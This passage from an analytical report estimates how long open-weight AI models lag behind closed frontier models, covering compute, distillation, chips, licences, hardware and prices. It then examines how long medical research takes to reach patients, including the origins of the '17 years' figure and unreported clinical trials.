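For GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, k is 11.4. The value of g is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists published estimates from 3 to 60. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho now puts g at about 10 once later training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher measured 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025 and expected about 20 for the following year.

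| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Predicted lag when k = 11.4 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27 months |
| 10 | 13 months |
| 20 | 10 months |
| 60 | 7 months |

Kimi K2.5 took less than six months. To get that from the formula, g would have to be about 170.

Scher's values are higher partly because they include every advantage a follower has, such as being able to copy the leader. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher found the least compute that any model had used to reach it by each date, and fitted a line to the decline. A commenter objected that the method looks unreliable because the results for single scores ranged from a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number. But dropping two models whose developers may have used compute wastefully lowered the top estimate only from 57 to 44, and left the bottom one at 16.

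At the lower values of g, other causes must account for much of the difference in compute. Over 173 days, a g of 3 reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.7, and a g of 10 reduces it by a factor of 3. Moonshot used 11.4 times less, so a factor of roughly four to seven remains unexplained. A second comparison, which doesn't rely on a speculative figure, gives a similar result. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the ECI after 93 days with an eighth of the compute, which leaves a factor of about five or six.

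### Methods that spread

Followers don't have to rediscover everything the leader learned. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. It scored 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90, and may have used about half the compute. Ho has also heard that Anthropic had its own reasoning model working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

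Ho nevertheless doubts that copying makes up for much of a tenfold gap in compute. Leading developers also read their followers' papers, and can hire their followers' researchers. Junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A company that understood a new method on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't teach them everything they need to know.

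To test how much anyone could gain from public knowledge, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year. That is below every value of g in the table, so public pretraining methods and data can't explain a lag of under a year unless they help much more at full scale.

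Algorithmic advances may well help open-weight developers catch up, but they help the leaders most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Ho, the switch cut the compute needed in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments by a factor of 6 on a tiny training run and 26 on a run thirty times larger. They extrapolated from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

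Chinese developers may benefit more from sharing than American ones. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) describes many Chinese companies deliberately building on each other's work, whereas in Silicon Valley technical secrets spread through conversations between friends.

### Training on a rival's answers

To distil a closed model, a company sends it a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. (In the strict sense, distillation uses the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text.)

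Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It alleges that MiniMax had at least ten million exchanges with the model, and Ho estimates that these could have supplied 100 billion tokens of training data. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models. In a memorandum of April 23, 2026, the White House said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but that they let foreign companies sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

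Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* with results from a hacking test. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which critics say Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws that Lebovic's team had discovered and kept private. The test has only ten scenarios, and the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1. But a model that only imitated Opus 4.6 would be unlikely to beat it on unpublished problems, so Z.ai probably made improvements of its own or relied less on Opus 4.6 than critics think. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 61 days after Opus 4.6 came out, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them.

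The best evidence on how much compute distillation can save comes from developers who distilled their own models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 percent, so a fairly large distilled model keeps much of the ability, while a tiny one keeps little. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, although GPT-5 mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Ho concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation may cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

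A saving of that size would cover most of the factor of four to seven left over earlier. Both numbers are rough, though, so their agreement doesn't show that distillation is the main cause. As scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, nobody outside the companies knows how much they distilled or what they gained from it. This pseudonymous analyst looked for a date when large-scale distillation might have begun, and found that the measured progress of Chinese developers had outpaced that of American ones since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 doesn't consider this good evidence, because catching up is easier than leading even without distillation, and the comparison covered the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which may have made lucky bets.

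Closed developers can make distillation harder by restricting access to their models' answers. They can offer their strongest models only to selected customers, and Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block attempts at distillation. Lambert thinks distillation explains a large part of the catch-up so far but will matter less in future. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. A follower has to build those tasks and pay for the attempts itself.

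### New skills from an old base model

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, instead of pretraining a new model. It used a larger and more varied set of simulated workplaces. AI agents built many of these, and another agent graded the results. By mid-August the model had gained seven points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, enough to tie with Kimi K3, and its score on ExploitBench had risen from 24.4 to 54.4 percent.

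This kind of progress suits followers, because they can add a skill without paying again for the whole model. In such cases the formula overstates the lag, because it compares the full cost of two training runs. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, says in Fast Company Middle East that the gap has shrunk because so much progress now comes from such further training and from giving models more time to work on a problem. But leaders can use the same methods, and extra training doesn't seem to supply every ability, since GLM-5.3 remained well below other top models on general knowledge.

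Part of the catch-up may also be in benchmark scores rather than in broader capability, since the Artificial Analysis index largely tests skills that improve readily with practice on similar tasks, according to scaling01. On that index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a provisional ECI score, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and the lags on private benchmarks are longer still, at eight to ten months. If Kimi K2.5 was really nine months behind GPT-5, a g of about 26, which is within Scher's range, would explain the lag.

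### Why cheaper training need not close the gap

A lag can persist because of what Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. By the time a follower can afford to train a model that matches the leader's old one, the leader has used the same improvements in hardware and methods to build a better one.

The earlier formula can be extended to show this. It compared a leader's old training run with a follower's new one. Suppose instead that the follower has k times less compute than the leader on any given day, and that both budgets grow by a factor of h each year. Then

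lag = ln k / (ln g + ln h) years

The lag stays the same as long as k does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts h at about 5 for the largest training runs. If k and g are both 10, the lag is seven months, close to several observed figures. But open-weight training runs have grown more slowly than the largest runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used only about one and a half times the compute of the R1 update released eight months earlier.

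Faster progress in methods increases g, which shortens the lag in months but doesn't necessarily shrink the score gap. If scores rise by a fixed amount each time compute or efficiency doubles, the score gap depends only on k. This may be why the catch-up times that Cloutier and colleagues measured kept falling in months but stayed between two and three times the average interval between closed releases.

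The lead shrinks when extra compute stops improving the results. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that the biggest spenders had almost nothing left to gain. The lead also shrank for a while after GPT-4, because OpenAI chose to make GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cheaper and faster rather than smarter, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That gave open-weight models time to catch up before reasoning models opened the gap again.

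Leaders can also increase k by raising their spending faster than everyone else. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

### Chips and money

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Ho. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the American lead may be growing.

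By the first formula, each doubling of k adds ln 2 / ln g years to the lag, which is three and a half months if g is 10 and nearly eight months if g is 3. Ho thinks the lag has not changed much so far because the overall difference in compute hasn't either. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, and China may eventually make enough good chips itself, but Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

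The formula can fail badly. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times the estimate for GPT-5. With a g of 10, a developer with Kimi K2.5's budget would need more than two years to match Mythos Preview. Yet on one index Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5, a model of the same class, within five months of Fable 5's release. Moonshot may have greatly increased its spending, or the guess may be wrong. Fable 5 may also have taken less compute to match than Mythos Preview would, because scaling01 thinks Anthropic probably distilled it from that larger model.

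### Secrecy and AI-assisted research

OpenAI described much of GPT-2's method in a 2019 paper but published almost nothing about GPT-4's method in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now spread mainly when they leak, when rivals discover them independently or when staff change jobs.

Companies even withhold facts about how fast they are improving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". But in November 2026 OpenAI published its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict text before any later training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of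 Intelligence*). Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that companies rarely share such data. Rivals can see from these curves how fast the two companies are improving, but not what methods they use.

METR also assessed the use of unreleased models to help build the next ones, an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI help with about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

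If a leader doubles its pace and its followers don't, the lag keeps growing. It will be six months longer than before for the level the leader reaches six months after speeding up.

Whether the lag keeps growing depends partly on what caused the speed-up. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the lag would not have to keep growing, because open-weight developers already use reinforcement learning.

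Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and may have applied two years of ordinary research at once. A one-time jump would put open-weight developers further behind temporarily, while a lasting acceleration would keep widening the gap.

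Open-weight developers also have AI to help them, though it is usually somewhat weaker than what the leading labs have. Z.ai, for example, used agents to build training tasks for GLM-5.3. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is at the frontier alongside Fable 5 on a test of writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that helps developers run experiments faster.

### Companies that could publish but may not

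An open-weight model can match a closed one only if its developer publishes the weights, and companies change their minds about doing so. Ho recounts that Mark Zuckerberg called open AI "the path forward" in July 2024, and that Meta later reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu moved from closed models toward open ones after DeepSeek published R1. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

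One company's decision to keep a model closed may not change the lag if others release equally good open-weight models. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 145.8 of an open-weight Qwen3 model from July. A decision that affected all Chinese developers would matter far more, because they make most of the leading open-weight models.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and offers simplified licences for open-source exports, so the government doesn't seem to want to stop companies from publishing weights. But a new model is not yet public when its developer applies for a licence, so even a quick review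 could add to the lag. If the government refused a licence, the rest of the world would have to wait for another developer to match the model.

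## Once weights are published, who can run them and who does?

Almost anyone may legally run Kimi K3, but very few people own a machine that can hold it. Everyone else can rent a machine or pay a company that runs the model, often on the day the weights come out. Someone who wants frontier performance on a home computer has to wait for much smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI found in a 2025 study that this took about six to twelve months.

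### What the licence permits

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone run, modify and resell K3, but larger companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition covers internal use, so a bank could run K3 on its own records without telling Moonshot. Building K3 into one feature of an app doesn't count as selling access to the model either. The licence therefore mainly affects cloud companies, though it could also affect everyone else's prices and choice of hosts.

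Permission to use the weights doesn't come with the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. K3 is typical. NVIDIA (2026), which makes the chips K3 runs on and has published its own version of the model, lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed.

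Without the training data, a researcher can't check whether it included the questions in a test, or retrain the model without certain documents to see what changes. Both require a fully open model, such as the one a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code.

### Fitting 2.8 trillion parameters into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all the weights in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The space they take is

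memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which gives these requirements:

| | 4 bits per parameter | 8 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB |
| Gaming cards needed (RTX 5090, 32 GB each) | 44 | 88 |
| One server with eight B300 GPUs (2.3 TB) | fits | does not fit |

The 4-bit column is the realistic one because, according to NVIDIA, Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards. The published weights take up slightly more than 1.4 TB because Moonshot stores some of them at higher precision. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, gives the size as 1.56 TB, which is slightly too large for a server with eight 192 GB GPUs (1.54 TB in total).

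The server also needs memory for the text it is processing. NVIDIA tested its version of K3 on eight B300 GPUs with texts of up to 196,608 tokens, less than a fifth of the length K3 can handle. Loading the model took about 18 minutes. Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs for serving many customers at once, according to Yotta Labs.

K3 does little arithmetic for its size. Most of its weights belong to 896 "experts", and each token passes through only 16 of them, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. A user could keep the weights on a disk and load only the ones each token needs, which is about 52 GB per token at 4 bits. With a disk that reads 10 GB a second, each token would take about five seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take almost an hour and a half.

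### What fits on one gaming card

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI asked how long it takes for a model small enough to run on a single gaming card to match the frontier. It first worked out how large such a model could be. The RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has about 29.8 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes). Epoch AI reserved 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software. The rest holds about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The limit for the previous card, the RTX 4090, was 28 billion.

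Epoch AI then used public leaderboards to find the best open-weight models under these limits. It fitted one straight line to their scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The average distance in time between the two lines is the lag:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
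| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two answers) | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

The lag in ordinary use is probably closer to the longest of these figures. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and the only measure based on users' preferences gives by far the longest lag. On that measure, however, the small models were improving faster than frontier models, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

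The allowance of 8,000 tokens is also low for reasoning models, which can average 20,000 tokens per answer. An answer of that length takes about 15 GiB of memory, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. The two small models with the highest Artificial Analysis scores in the study each have more than 30 billion. They could still fit if the memory needed for long answers were reduced, which is possible, but the study's limits look generous.

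Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed no update of the study as of December 3, 2026. The 2026 evidence is weaker because it measures gaps in scores rather than time lags. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one GPU was 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on one server was 10 points below.

A forecast from mid-2026 suggests a longer lag than Epoch AI found. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 as capable as a closed model from about December 2025, so the lag from closed model to single RTX 5090 would be around two years. Osman called his estimate conservative. Even so, the lag seen in 2025 may not hold for models whose main strength is long tasks, because those models need more memory for text.

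### Renting instead of owning

A user who rents a GPU server by the hour has full control of the weights and can fine-tune them. A user who only needs answers can pay a hosting company per token, as with a closed model. This user has to trust the host with their text, but can choose a host in a particular country and switch to another if the price rises.

Hosted open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. Besides the costs of its long simulated attack, AISI published costs for single hacking tasks:

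| Models compared | Long simulated attack (100 million tokens) | Average task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because it shows the cost of finished work. By that measure, V4 Pro is 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 rather than about 70 times, probably because it uses more tokens per task. Mozilla reports that in August, after AISI's July study, DeepSeek raised V4 Pro's output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Even at 4.6 times the old cost, the long run would cost less than $6.

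Anyone who can't afford a capability today can wait for it to get cheaper. If the price falls by a factor of f each year, the wait until it is c times lower is

wait = ln c / ln f years

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that f is about 13. It tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

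Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices at a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted prices only about halved each year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Wait for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13-fold | 11 months |
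| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Zhu | about 2-fold | 38 months |

Roodman's figure is the price for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's describes posted prices across the market. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because the number of tokens reasoning models used grew faster than the price per token fell. A user who stays with one provider, or always buys the newest reasoning model, may therefore benefit little from the 13-fold fall.

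Closed models can be cheap too. The model that answered for four hundredths of a cent was GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat to closed developers because those developers' own older levels of performance also keep getting cheaper.

### Who uses them

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on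 Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so the developers' sales figures would not include any of this use. Even a product's customers may not know which model it uses. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

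The committees wanted to warn against this dependence, and three companies are too few to show how common it is. But the companies supplied the details themselves and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The investigation also reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy can serve millions of people and an automated test may download the same model hundreds of times.

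Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers found that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. These figures account for 100 percent of the developers counted, so they appear to leave out those who use neither. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones. Asked about obstacles, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 23 percent named the difficulty of deployment, and 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Cost may rank first despite low token prices because a company that runs its own server pays for it even when nobody is using it.

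Mozilla promotes open software, but its report also uses traffic data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many model providers. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens there were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. These figures measure actual use, but they are not market shares because they leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and everyone who runs a model privately. Customers who come to a marketplace to compare prices are also more likely than most to choose a cheap model.

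### How much time this adds

A large firm can start using a model the day its weights are published if it uses a host, as was possible with K3. A firm that runs the model itself waits a little longer. NVIDIA's version of K3 came out 18 days after Moonshot published the weights, and users still had to install a software patch. Building a model into a product can take months. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Much of that work would also be necessary with a closed model, so open weights cause only part of the delay.

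A university group can also start using the model immediately through a hosting service. To fine-tune the model or study how it works internally, the group can rent a server for a few days, and any delay then depends mostly on its budget. A project that costs three times that budget would become affordable in about five months if costs fell at Roodman's rate, or 18 months at Zhu's.

An individual who is content with a hosted model doesn't have to wait either, but running an equally good one on a gaming card means waiting longer. The lag of 6.3 to 12.4 months that Epoch AI found for gaming cards includes the time open-weight models of any size need to catch up, which Epoch AI later put at an average of 3.5 months for 2023 to 2025. The card's limited memory therefore added roughly three to nine months, although the two studies used different measures. Phones are further behind. The investor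 Tunguz found that a model small enough for a phone matched GPT-4o after 23 months on one test of short programming problems.

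## How long does medical research take to reach patients and the public?

A medical finding can be delayed at several points, and only some of these delays protect patients. A trial's results may take two or three years to come out, and about a third of trials in the main US studies had no public results when researchers checked. After a trial shows that a treatment works, 15 years or more have often passed before half of patients received it. Once a new drug is on sale, patents usually keep cheap copies off the US market for 12 to 14 years.

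### Where "17 years" comes from

People who write about health policy often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The usual source is Balas and Boren (2000), in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. They didn't follow any treatment for 17 years. They estimated how long each stage of the process takes and added the stages together, and the longest stage came from this calculation:

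1. They chose nine procedures and noted the year of each one's landmark trial and a recent rate of use.
2. They divided each rate by the number of years since the trial. On average, use had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year.
3. At that speed, a procedure that nobody used at the time of the trial would reach 50 percent of patients in 50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years.
4. Evidence takes at least 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks, so they subtracted that, which left 9.3 years for doctors to act on it.

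The 6.3 years, the 9.3 years and a little over a year for getting a study published make 17.

The nine procedures differ enormously. The last column below is a new calculation from their data, which dates each rate of use by the source they cite for it. (The same dates reproduce their average of 3.2 points.)

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use | Years to reach 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
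| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% | 8 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% | 11 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% | 12 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% | 13 |
| Test for hidden blood in stool | 1986 | 17% | 18 |
| Diabetic eye exam | 1981 | 38.4% | 21 |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% | 26 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% | 28 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% | 45 |

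These waits average about 20 years. Balas and Boren's method gives 15.6 because it averages the speeds first and then converts the result into a time, which gives the slowest procedures less weight. Averaging the waits directly would raise their 17-year figure to 21 or 22. Their table also dates the foot-care trial to 1993, while their reference list dates it to 1989. With the earlier date, their method gives 16.7 years instead of 15.6.

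Seventeen years may still be a reasonable rough guess, but it comes from one simple model, in which use starts at zero and grows in a straight line, and a treatment has arrived when half of patients get it. Balas and Boren themselves asked whether 50 percent was high enough to count as success.

People soon began citing the number without these details. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential US report on the quality of health care, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of better treatments and their use in routine care. But Balas and Boren had measured adoption from the landmark trial, which can come long after the discovery.

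### Other ways to get 17

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that hardly any two measured the same thing. Two other works had also estimated 17 years, but for different intervals.

In one of them, Grant and colleagues (2003) traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of scientific papers. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, a substance that helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for intravenous feeding and 17 years for the other three advances. These figures measure how long research took to build on earlier research, not how quickly hospitals adopted the results. In the other, Wratschko (2009) put the time from a drug's discovery to its sale at between 10 years and a maximum of 17.

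Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement may partly reflect limits on measurement. Citation indexes, records and memories cover only a limited period, so studies tend to miss the longest delays. They also found that Balas and Boren took their estimate for one stage from a study that gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Using the full range changes the overall estimate from 17 years to between 17 and 23.

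Experts took 13 years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs after trials had supported them, according to Balas and Boren. Doctors can also adopt a treatment too quickly. Morris and colleagues note that for 25 years doctors widely gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive drug, with no evidence that it worked.

The lag is longer when measured from the first scientific description of a treatment. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) took treatments whose clinical studies had each been cited more than 1,000 times and traced each treatment back to the first paper that described it. According to a summary by Morris and colleagues, the median time from first description to highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of cases took between 14 and 44 years. These figures don't include the further years before a treatment is adopted in routine care.

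The 24-year figure also covers only successes. An earlier study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) started instead with 101 papers from 1979 to 1983 in which researchers promised a major medical use for a laboratory finding. Two decades later, only 27 of the promised technologies had been tested in a published randomised trial, and only one was in extensive use.

More recently, Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, timed five practices in cancer control, including mammography and vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The time from the landmark publication to 50 percent use ranged from 13 to 21 years and averaged 15. Because they measured from publication to 50 percent use, their average should be compared with the 15.6 years in step 3 above, and by that comparison almost nothing has changed. They instead compare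 it with 17 years and call it a marginal improvement. The time from an official guideline to 50 percent use ranged from minus 4 to 12 years. The negative figure is for a practice that half of patients were already getting before the guideline came out.

### Finished trials with no public results

All these estimates start from a published result, but many trials never produce one. In *Publication of NIH funded trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (2012), Ross, Tse and colleagues followed 635 trials that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund and that had ended by December 2008. Within 30 months of ending, 46 percent had been published in a journal indexed by Medline, the main database of medical papers. After a median of 51 months, 32 percent were still unpublished. Those trials had enrolled, or planned to enroll, about 60,000 people.

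Among published trials, the median time to publication was 23 months. But only 54 percent of the trials that Ross and colleagues could follow for at least 42 months had been published by then, so the median for all trials, including unpublished ones, was roughly three years.

Since 2007, US law has required many trials to post a summary of their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year, whether or not a journal publishes them. The year runs from the last patient's final check-up for the trial's main outcome. The detailed rules took effect only in 2017, and the first trials under them were due to report results in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials that were due by September 2019 and did not have official permission to report late.

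Only 40.9 percent of the trials had reported results on time, and 63.8 percent had reported them at all. The median delay was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. This median also accounts for trials that had not yet reported, so it avoids the flaw in the 23-month figure above. It is much shorter than three years partly because results can be posted in a registry without a journal's approval.

A newer count suggests that reporting has improved somewhat. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that the law very probably covers. The comparable figure from DeVito and colleagues is 36.2 percent, the share of trials that had never reported results. Their 59 percent figure also includes trials that reported late. The two counts used different criteria to select trials, so the true change could be smaller or larger than the 6.6-point difference.

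When the FDA announced this count, its commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but the evidence doesn't support blaming companies most. In DeVito and colleagues' data, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4 percent reported on time. Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, explains in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies have departments for this work and that academic medical centres need to provide more support. Late reporting by academic centres therefore looks like neglect. Commercial motives are more plausible for company trials that missed the deadline, because these were more likely than other overdue trials to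 stay unreported.

Sponsors also face little risk of a fine. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials, but in July its *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more notices, sent in October.

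### Embargoes, preprints and free access

Journals also delay the release of findings. The shortest delay is the press embargo, under which a journal sends reporters a paper some days early on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. A stricter policy dates from 1969, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* began to refuse results that had already appeared elsewhere. Other journals followed, which gave researchers a reason to keep their findings to themselves during months of review.

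The COVID-19 pandemic weakened that custom. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before any journal has reviewed it. The main server for medical preprints, medRxiv, had opened only in June 2019. Fraser and colleagues (2021) counted about 125,000 papers on COVID-19 in the ten months after the first confirmed case, including more than 30,000 preprints.

The best example of the benefit of releasing results early is dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. On June 16, 2020, researchers running the British RECOVERY trial announced that the drug cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third, and Britain approved this use the same day. The preprint followed on June 22 and the journal article on July 17. Waiting for the journal article would have delayed approval by a month during the pandemic. Britain could approve the use so quickly because doctors had prescribed dexamethasone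 for decades and knew its side effects.

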